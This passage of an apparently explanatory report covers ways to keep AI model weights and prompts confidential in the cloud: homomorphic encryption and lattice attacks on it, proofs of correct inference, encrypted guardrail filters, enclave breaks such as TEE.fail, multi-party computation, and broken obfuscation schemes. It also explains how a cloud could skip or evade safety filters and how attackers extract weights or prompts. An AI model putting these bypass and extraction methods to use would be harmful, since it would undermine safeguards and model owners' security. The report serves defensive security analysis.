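The absolute numbers in this example mean little. For n = 256, the simplified formula gives 2⁶⁴, while the panel's estimate for the smallest ML-KEM version is far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The example shows only how much less a larger N might help against an improved version of the attack.

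A large N doesn't by itself make CKKS easier to break. CKKS designers use a larger N to allow a longer modulus, so ordinary attacks take about 2¹²⁸ operations at every size, while the new algorithm takes longer as N grows. The lower rank probably helps the attacker, and the modulus might too, since it has up to 1,747 bits at N = 65,536 but only 12 in ML-KEM. Ryan notes that the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all strongly affect whether such an attack succeeds. CKKS may therefore become vulnerable before ML-KEM, though nobody has shown this.

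TFHE looks more like ML-KEM. The sample settings from Bossuat and colleagues use degrees of 512 to 2,048 and keys with up to four polynomials. A version of CKKS with several shorter polynomials in its key might also be possible, but it would probably be slower and might not be a lasting solution. *Beyond LWE* describes how to convert a problem of rank k with modulus q into one of rank 1 with modulus q^k and larger errors. A sufficiently good attack on rank 1 with large moduli would therefore extend to higher ranks.

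Some early homomorphic encryption schemes used *NTRU*, another structured lattice problem. Attacks that exploit its structure work only if the modulus is large compared with N, so they broke several homomorphic schemes but not ordinary NTRU encryption. By a formula that Bossuat and colleagues cite, an NTRU-based scheme with N = 65,536 and errors of the usual size would need a modulus below about 36 bits to resist these attacks, which is too small for even one typical CKKS level.

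### Attacks on ordinary computers, and other quantum claims

CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles always take exponential time to solve. These attacks are slightly *subexponential*, so for large enough problems they are faster than any exponential method.

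In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to work out such an attack for keys whose entries are 0 or 1. For one ciphertext, the exponent in the running time is proportional to Nr/√log(Nr), where r depends on the size of the errors. The errors in CKKS mostly lie between −19 and 19, which would make r about 8.

With N = 65,536 and unknown constants ignored, the attack would take around 2¹²⁰⁰⁰⁰ operations, while trying every possible key would take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The attack becomes faster than trying every key only when the square root exceeds 8, which would require an N of about 2⁶¹. Smart's paper likewise describes the sizes at which the method would become useful as astronomical, and doesn't present it as a practical attack.

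Other recent work targets plain learning with errors, which has no polynomial structure. An efficient attack on this problem would break every scheme in this family. In April 2024, Yilei Chen proposed a fast quantum algorithm for some versions of the problem. Smart pointed out in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that fully homomorphic encryption depends on the same problem. Chen withdrew the claim within days, after other researchers found a flaw.

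Daniel Simon, whose earlier work inspired the best-known quantum attack on today's internet encryption, also claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems on 6 August 2026. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) recounts that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved within nine days that the algorithm could not work. It discards so much information that no better analysis could make it work.

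*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), whose main result ChatGPT found, solves a problem closely related to learning with errors. The algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number of specially prepared quantum states, but the known way of converting learning with errors into this problem supplies only a polynomial number. The algorithm would become an attack if someone found a conversion that supplies enough states or a version of the algorithm that needs fewer.

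### Weights that stay in storage for years

Attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once a better attack exists, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* (2024) warns that future quantum computers could break messages people send today, even if the machines take decades to build. An eavesdropper has to intercept those messages first, but a cloud that runs an encrypted model already stores all the weights, the public key and every encrypted question. The owner can't check whether the cloud has deleted them.

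How much this matters depends on how long the data stay sensitive. A ten-year-old language model might be of little use to a competitor, but its weights could still reveal private training data or trade secrets. Users' medical questions can remain sensitive for a lifetime.

To reduce the risk, many web browsers now set up connections with both ML-KEM and an older method, so an attacker has to break both to read recorded traffic. A model owner can add a second layer of encryption while uploading the weights, but the cloud has to remove it before computing, so the stored weights depend on lattice encryption alone. Switching to another homomorphic scheme doesn't reduce the risk much either, because BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE all rely on versions of learning with errors.

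CIRG advises organisations that adopt the NIST standards to choose the highest security level their application can support. For an owner using CKKS, that would mean moving from 128-bit to 192-bit or 256-bit settings. The larger margin would help against gradual improvements in ordinary attacks, but probably much less against a practical version of Anthropic's algorithm. It would not protect weights that the cloud had already saved under the old settings.

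## What stays exposed, and how trusted hardware compares

Homomorphic encryption hides the numbers in a model, but the cloud can still see how the model is built and can return a false result, even if the secret key never leaks. Users can also learn about the model from its answers, and nobody can easily check what they ask.

### The architecture and the traffic

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a model's architecture as essentially the order and layout of its mathematical operations, and they count it among the things an owner wants to keep secret. A cloud needs this information to run an encrypted model. The rotations, multiplications and refreshes it performs let it work out the number of layers, the size of each matrix and roughly how many weights the model has. It also sees the coefficients of the polynomials that replace functions such as softmax. The owner chose these coefficients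 to fit the range of values inside the model, so they reveal something about that range.

Padding can hide some of this. If the owner doubles both dimensions of a matrix by adding encrypted zeros, the cloud can't distinguish the zeros from real weights and learns only a maximum size. But the cloud must also store and multiply four times as many weights. The architecture of a fine-tuned public model is already known, but a company with an unpublished design would be revealing that design to the cloud.

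The cloud provider also knows who is asking. Belfort says Bel-0's encryption can't hide the time, network address or size of a request. Users also have to trust the software on their own device, because it handles the unencrypted prompt and holds the key.

### Proving that the cloud ran the right model

The cloud could save money by running a smaller model and returning its encrypted answer, which would look as valid as any other. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers of ordinary AI services also have no guarantee that the intended model answered them.

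When the weights are encrypted, an attacker can also use a false result to commit theft. The Silver Platter attack and the single-request attack on the secret key both rely on a key holder decrypting something that isn't a genuine answer. A key holder who first checked a proof that the ciphertext came from the agreed computation would refuse both requests.

Without such proofs, the owner can still spot-check the cloud by sending encrypted test questions from ordinary-looking accounts and comparing the answers with those of an unencrypted copy of the model. If the cloud substitutes another model for 1% of requests, 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching it. Spot checks do nothing against an attack that needs only one altered answer, sent to an accomplice.

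Many proof systems turn the computation into polynomials and check them at random points. Suppose the cloud claims that (1 + 2X)(3 + X) = 3 + 7X + 2X². The verifier picks X = 10 and gets 21 × 13 = 273 on the left and 3 + 70 + 200 = 273 on the right. If the cloud had claimed 8X instead of 7X, the right side would be 283. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at at most two points, so a false claim almost never passes when the point is picked at random from a large range. Before the verifier reveals the point, the cloud has to *commit* to its polynomials by sending a short fingerprint of them, so it can't change them afterward.

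This method works well for adding ciphertexts but not for rescaling or key switching, because those operations round numbers or split them into pieces. To prove that 20,002 divided by 50 rounds to 400, the cloud supplies 400 and the remainder, 2. The verifier checks that 400 × 50 + 2 = 20,002 and that the remainder is small. Without the second check, the cloud could claim 300 with a remainder of 5,002.

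In 2025, Cascudo, Costache and colleagues presented what they call the first practical proof system for CKKS in *Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*. Its range checks took 25 seconds per ciphertext multiplication on 48 processor threads, while the multiplication itself takes about 8 milliseconds in one of their settings. Their follow-up work, *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, greatly reduces the computation these checks need by packing many small numbers into one polynomial. The test networks had only 30 inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs, and the largest needed 192 ciphertext multiplications. It is still unknown whether the method can prove bootstrapping efficiently.

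Proofs for exact schemes such as BFV are further along:

- Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Laminate*, measured a computation with about 17 billion additions and multiplications. One version has an overhead of 21 to 33 times the encrypted computation alone and produces proofs of 52 to 54 MB. Another reduces the overhead to 10 to 14 times, with larger proofs. Earlier drafts contained an error that a dishonest cloud could have exploited, which they corrected in May 2026.
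- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lasagne*, estimate 6 to 12 minutes on one processor core to prove a computation with a million operations. An earlier system needed 2.27 hours.
- *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* covers only matrix products, but its proofs take up at most 250 kB, and for large matrices, checking one takes less time than computing the product without encryption.

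A language model also needs bootstrapping. *Proving Correct Execution of TFHE's Bootstrapping using plonky2* (Tremblay Thibault, 2025) reports just under 20 minutes to prove one TFHE bootstrap and less than 10 milliseconds to check the proof. At 20 minutes each, proving the 5,890 bootstraps that *Cerium* needs for a 128-token prompt would take 82 days on one machine. A CKKS bootstrap would probably take longer to prove because it refreshes thousands of values at once. Many machines could share the work.

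Proofs would also catch computing errors that an attacker deliberately causes. Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, warns that attackers can still aim lasers at a chip or monitor its physical signals while it computes on encrypted data. Monitoring is a serious threat if the chip holds unencrypted weights, but if the weights are encrypted, it should reveal little more than the ciphertexts the cloud already has.

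### What users can learn from the answers

Anyone who receives readable answers can use them to train an imitation, even if the owner encrypted the original weights. Users can copy a simple model exactly. If a credit-scoring model computes a weighted sum of 20 details plus a constant and returns the full score, a user needs 21 questions, one with every detail set to 0 and one for each detail with only that detail set to 1. Copying a language model takes a large collection of prompts and answers and produces only an approximation, but that can still be useful to someone who mainly wants the original's skill at one task.

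Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a model's owner needs defences against extraction through the deployed service as well as theft of the model files. Returning only the chosen token, instead of the scores for every token, gives someone trying to copy the model less information. The query limits that Zama recommends also help, but the owner can't look for suspicious series of queries if it can't read them.

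For now, the slowness of encrypted inference also limits copying of the model. At Bel-0's announced two tokens per second, generating 100 million tokens of answers would take 579 days. The delay offers little protection if the owner also sells fast, unencrypted access to the same model.

### Screening prompts nobody can read

AI providers commonly use *guardrails*, separate filters that block harmful requests or answers. A provider that can't read a prompt can't apply them in the usual way. A filter on the user's device wouldn't solve this, because a malicious user could remove it.

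Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, run the filter under encryption too. The user holds the secret key, and the server can read the weights of both the language model, Llama 3 8B, and the filters. A filter computes an encrypted score, and the server uses polynomials to compare it with a threshold. The result, g, is close to 1 for an acceptable request and close to 0 for a harmful one. The server then returns

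gY + (1 − g)R,

where Y is the model's answer and R is a standard refusal. The server never learns which one the user receives.

The comparison is approximate, so g might be 0.01 instead of 0 and leave a faint trace of the blocked answer in the result. The server hides the trace with random noise, which it scales by 1 − g so that accepted answers stay almost unchanged. The server applies the polynomials, which have degrees 15, 27 and 29, one after another, and this takes at least 14 levels.

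Min and colleagues tested three filters under encryption, one that classifies the prompt and two that use signals from inside the language model. They report that the filters made nearly the same decisions as they did without encryption. The filters differ in how well they block attacks, how much time and memory they add, and how they treat harmless prompts.

This restores the filter, but because its decision is encrypted, the provider can't warn or suspend a user who repeatedly triggers it. A dishonest cloud could also skip the filter, and only a proof of correct computation would reveal that. If the weights are secret, the owner would have to encrypt any secret filter as well, which adds to the storage and computing time.

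### Three other ways to hide a model

| Approach | Whom the owner has to trust | Overhead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with a confidential GPU | The chip makers, and whoever can physically reach the machine | Small | Hardware attacks expose the keys |
| Computation split between several servers | The operators not to collude | Seconds to minutes per token for large models | Collusion exposes everything |
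| Lightweight transformation | The designer's argument that nobody can undo it | From almost none to about 30% in typical tests | Researchers keep breaking such schemes |

### Enclaves and confidential GPUs

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged homomorphic encryption too immature for large-scale inference and based their design on enclaves. The model owner keeps the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key to the enclave only after checking the enclave's signed attestation.

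Most of the computation has to run on a GPU, so the protection must extend to it. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, can decrypt the weights and keep them in protected memory. With other GPUs, the processor's enclave has to include the GPU. In both cases the GPU multiplies unencrypted numbers, so it avoids the enormous slowdown of homomorphic encryption. An enclave can also hide the model's architecture.

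Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite advice from the research organisation RAND, whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states, and RAND recommends them for models with dangerous capabilities. At these levels it strongly recommends confidential computing, when available, with three conditions:

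- The enclave must include protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be generated and stored inside the enclave.
- The code must be fixed in advance, audited and signed, and the audit must confirm that it doesn't leak the weights.

Four months later, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called *TEE.fail*. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its motherboard slot and must also compromise the operating system's kernel. The attack takes three minutes. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, puts the device's cost at about $1,000.

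SC Media explains that the processors encrypt their memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out a key. Homomorphic encryption prevents this by adding fresh randomness to every ciphertext.

The most valuable thing the researchers extracted was the key that signs attestations, in some cases from fully updated machines that Intel's own checks rated as trusted. A cloud operator with that key could steal a model as follows:

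1. The operator signs a false statement that the owner's program is running in an enclave.
2. The owner's key service accepts the signature and releases the decryption key.
3. The operator decrypts the weights on an ordinary, unprotected machine.

Confidential GPUs don't prevent this. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying the stolen keys let attackers run AI workloads "without any TEE protections" despite Nvidia's confidential computing. SecurityWeek explains that Nvidia's system relies on the processor's protected virtual machines as its trust anchor, so breaking them also breaks the GPU's attestation.

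*TEE.fail* works on DDR5 memory and against the latest protections from Intel and AMD. Two attacks published shortly before it, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on the older DDR4. SC Media reports that neither company plans to fix the problem. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes other attacks on enclaves, such as HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory, and CacheWarp (2023), which targeted AMD's enclaves and needed only software.

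Physical access is hard for an outside hacker to get, but the cloud operator owns the machines and controls their operating systems. The attacked systems also seem to fail RAND's first condition. Enclaves therefore still protect against outsiders and against staff who can't open the servers, but much less against the operator.

### Splitting the computation between servers

In *secure multi-party computation*, several servers each hold a random-looking share of every secret number. To share the weight 4, the owner might give 9 to one cloud provider and −5 to another. Neither share reveals anything on its own, and the servers can add shared numbers without communicating.

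Multiplication needs some preparation. Suppose the servers want to multiply the shared weight 4 by a shared input of 3. Beforehand, they receive shares of two random numbers, say 5 and 2, and of their product, 10. They reveal only the differences 4 − 5 = −1 and 3 − 2 = 1, which say nothing about the weight or the input because 5 and 2 are random. The product is then

10 + (−1) × 2 + 1 × 5 + (−1) × 1 = 12.

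Each server computes its share of this sum from its shares of 5, 2 and 10. No server needs a key that decrypts the model, and the shares are far smaller than homomorphic ciphertexts.

The servers have to exchange messages for every round of multiplications, and functions such as softmax take many rounds. Prem AI, which sells private AI services, says current systems need seconds to minutes per token for large models. Homomorphic encryption now looks more competitive by comparison, since Bel-0 takes about half a second per token, though its weights are readable.

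The method also depends on the servers not colluding, and the owner could not detect collusion. Two providers could add their shares, 9 and −5, to recover the weight, 4. Belikov and Fedotov (2026) consider this assumption hard to satisfy in many real deployments in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*. The owner could still choose two rival companies in different countries, which may be easier to accept than trusting one operator completely.

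### Lightweight transformations

Some systems disguise numbers instead of encrypting them in the usual sense. For example, multiplying the input (1, 2, 3) by a matrix with the rows (2, 1), (0, 4) and (3, 5) gives (11, 24). If the owner shuffles the rows into the order (3, 5), (2, 1), (0, 4) and shuffles the input the same way, into (3, 1, 2), the product is the same. The cloud does an ordinary multiplication without knowing the original order.

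However, the shuffled matrix still contains every real weight. If the original matrix is public, anyone can find the secret order by matching its rows with the shuffled ones. Keeping the weights secret gives the owner more protection, but a fine-tuned version of a public model may resemble the original closely enough for the same approach to work.

Buban, Zhang and colleagues propose a more elaborate version called *equivariant encryption* in *Encrypted Large Model Inference* (2025). The owner transforms the model once, and the server then works directly on transformed inputs, including for functions such as SiLU. They claim almost no loss of speed and no loss of accuracy. But they base its security on a "large combinatorial space", meaning too many possible transformations to try them all.

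A large number of keys doesn't make a cipher secure. A newspaper cryptogram that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet people solve it with a pencil by looking for common letters and words. Equivariant encryption has no proof comparable to the one for CKKS, which shows that an attacker who sees only ciphertexts can't read them without solving the learning with errors problem.

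In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attack KV-Cloak and show that counting the possible shuffles can overstate a scheme's security. To disguise the values a language model stores about its prompt, KV-Cloak shuffles them within blocks and mixes them with secret matrices. A block of 16 rows has about 21 trillion possible orders. But if the attacker sends a prompt that repeats one word, the rows are identical except for a marker that KV-Cloak adds to one of them, so only 16 cases are distinguishable.

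By comparing these cases, the attacker can calculate enough of the secret matrices to undo the disguise on other users' prompts. Yi and colleagues recovered all the tokens in each block but not their order, then used a language model to put them in a likely order. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability. Two other schemes fail in the same way. The attack works only if the secrets stay the same between the attacker's prompt and the victim's, and it recovers prompts sent to a public model, not secret weights.

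Other attacks in 2026 targeted the weights themselves. In these designs, an enclave holds the key to a disguise, and a fast but untrusted GPU multiplies by the disguised weights:

- *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on schemes that reuse their secret noise patterns. The attacker obtains the complete protected model and can also bypass the checks meant to detect tampering. Unlike many earlier attacks, this one doesn't require a similar public model.
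- *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks ArrowCloak, a scheme that was itself a response to an earlier attack called ArrowMatch. ArrowCloak adds multiples of a shared mask to the weights before shuffling them, and the attack exploits the regular pattern this leaves behind.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists many similar schemes and criticises them for combining algebraic tricks without a systematic basis. One scheme changes only about 0.002% of the weights and keeps the original values in an enclave.

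Belikov and Fedotov avoid one common mistake by mixing each batch of values with a fresh random matrix A. The GPU receives AH instead of the hidden values H and multiplies it by the weights W. The enclave then multiplies the result by the inverse of A to get HW. This took about 20% to 30% longer than sending H undisguised in most of their tests, and up to 50% longer for the largest batch. The GPU reads W directly, so the method protects users' prompts but not the owner's model weights.

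### Whether the 2025 judgement still holds

The June 2025 judgement is partly out of date for small models with encrypted prompts, since Bel-0 is fast enough for overnight work. Al Badawi and colleagues considered encrypted inference impractical for many applications where people wait for an answer, but their review appeared half a year before Bel-0.

It still holds for encrypted weights at the scale of leading models. The largest models have up to a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and a model with one trillion has 125 times as many as the one Bel-0 runs. If the time grew in proportion, each token would take 62 to 75 seconds on the same eight GPUs with readable weights. Encrypting the weights would raise this to between one and a half and four minutes, based on measured slowdowns of 46% to about threefold.

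Even that assumes the model fits in memory. At the sizes estimated earlier, a trillion encrypted weights would take 50 to 400 TB, while eight B200s have about 1.4 TB of memory combined. All these figures for encrypted weights are extrapolations from much smaller networks.

The case for trusted hardware has changed more since June 2025. An owner who has to run a large model on someone else's machines still has no practical substitute for enclaves, but *TEE.fail* showed that their protection depends on who can open the server. The owner can reduce that risk by renting space for its own locked and monitored machines, or by having someone independent of the cloud operator control access to them.
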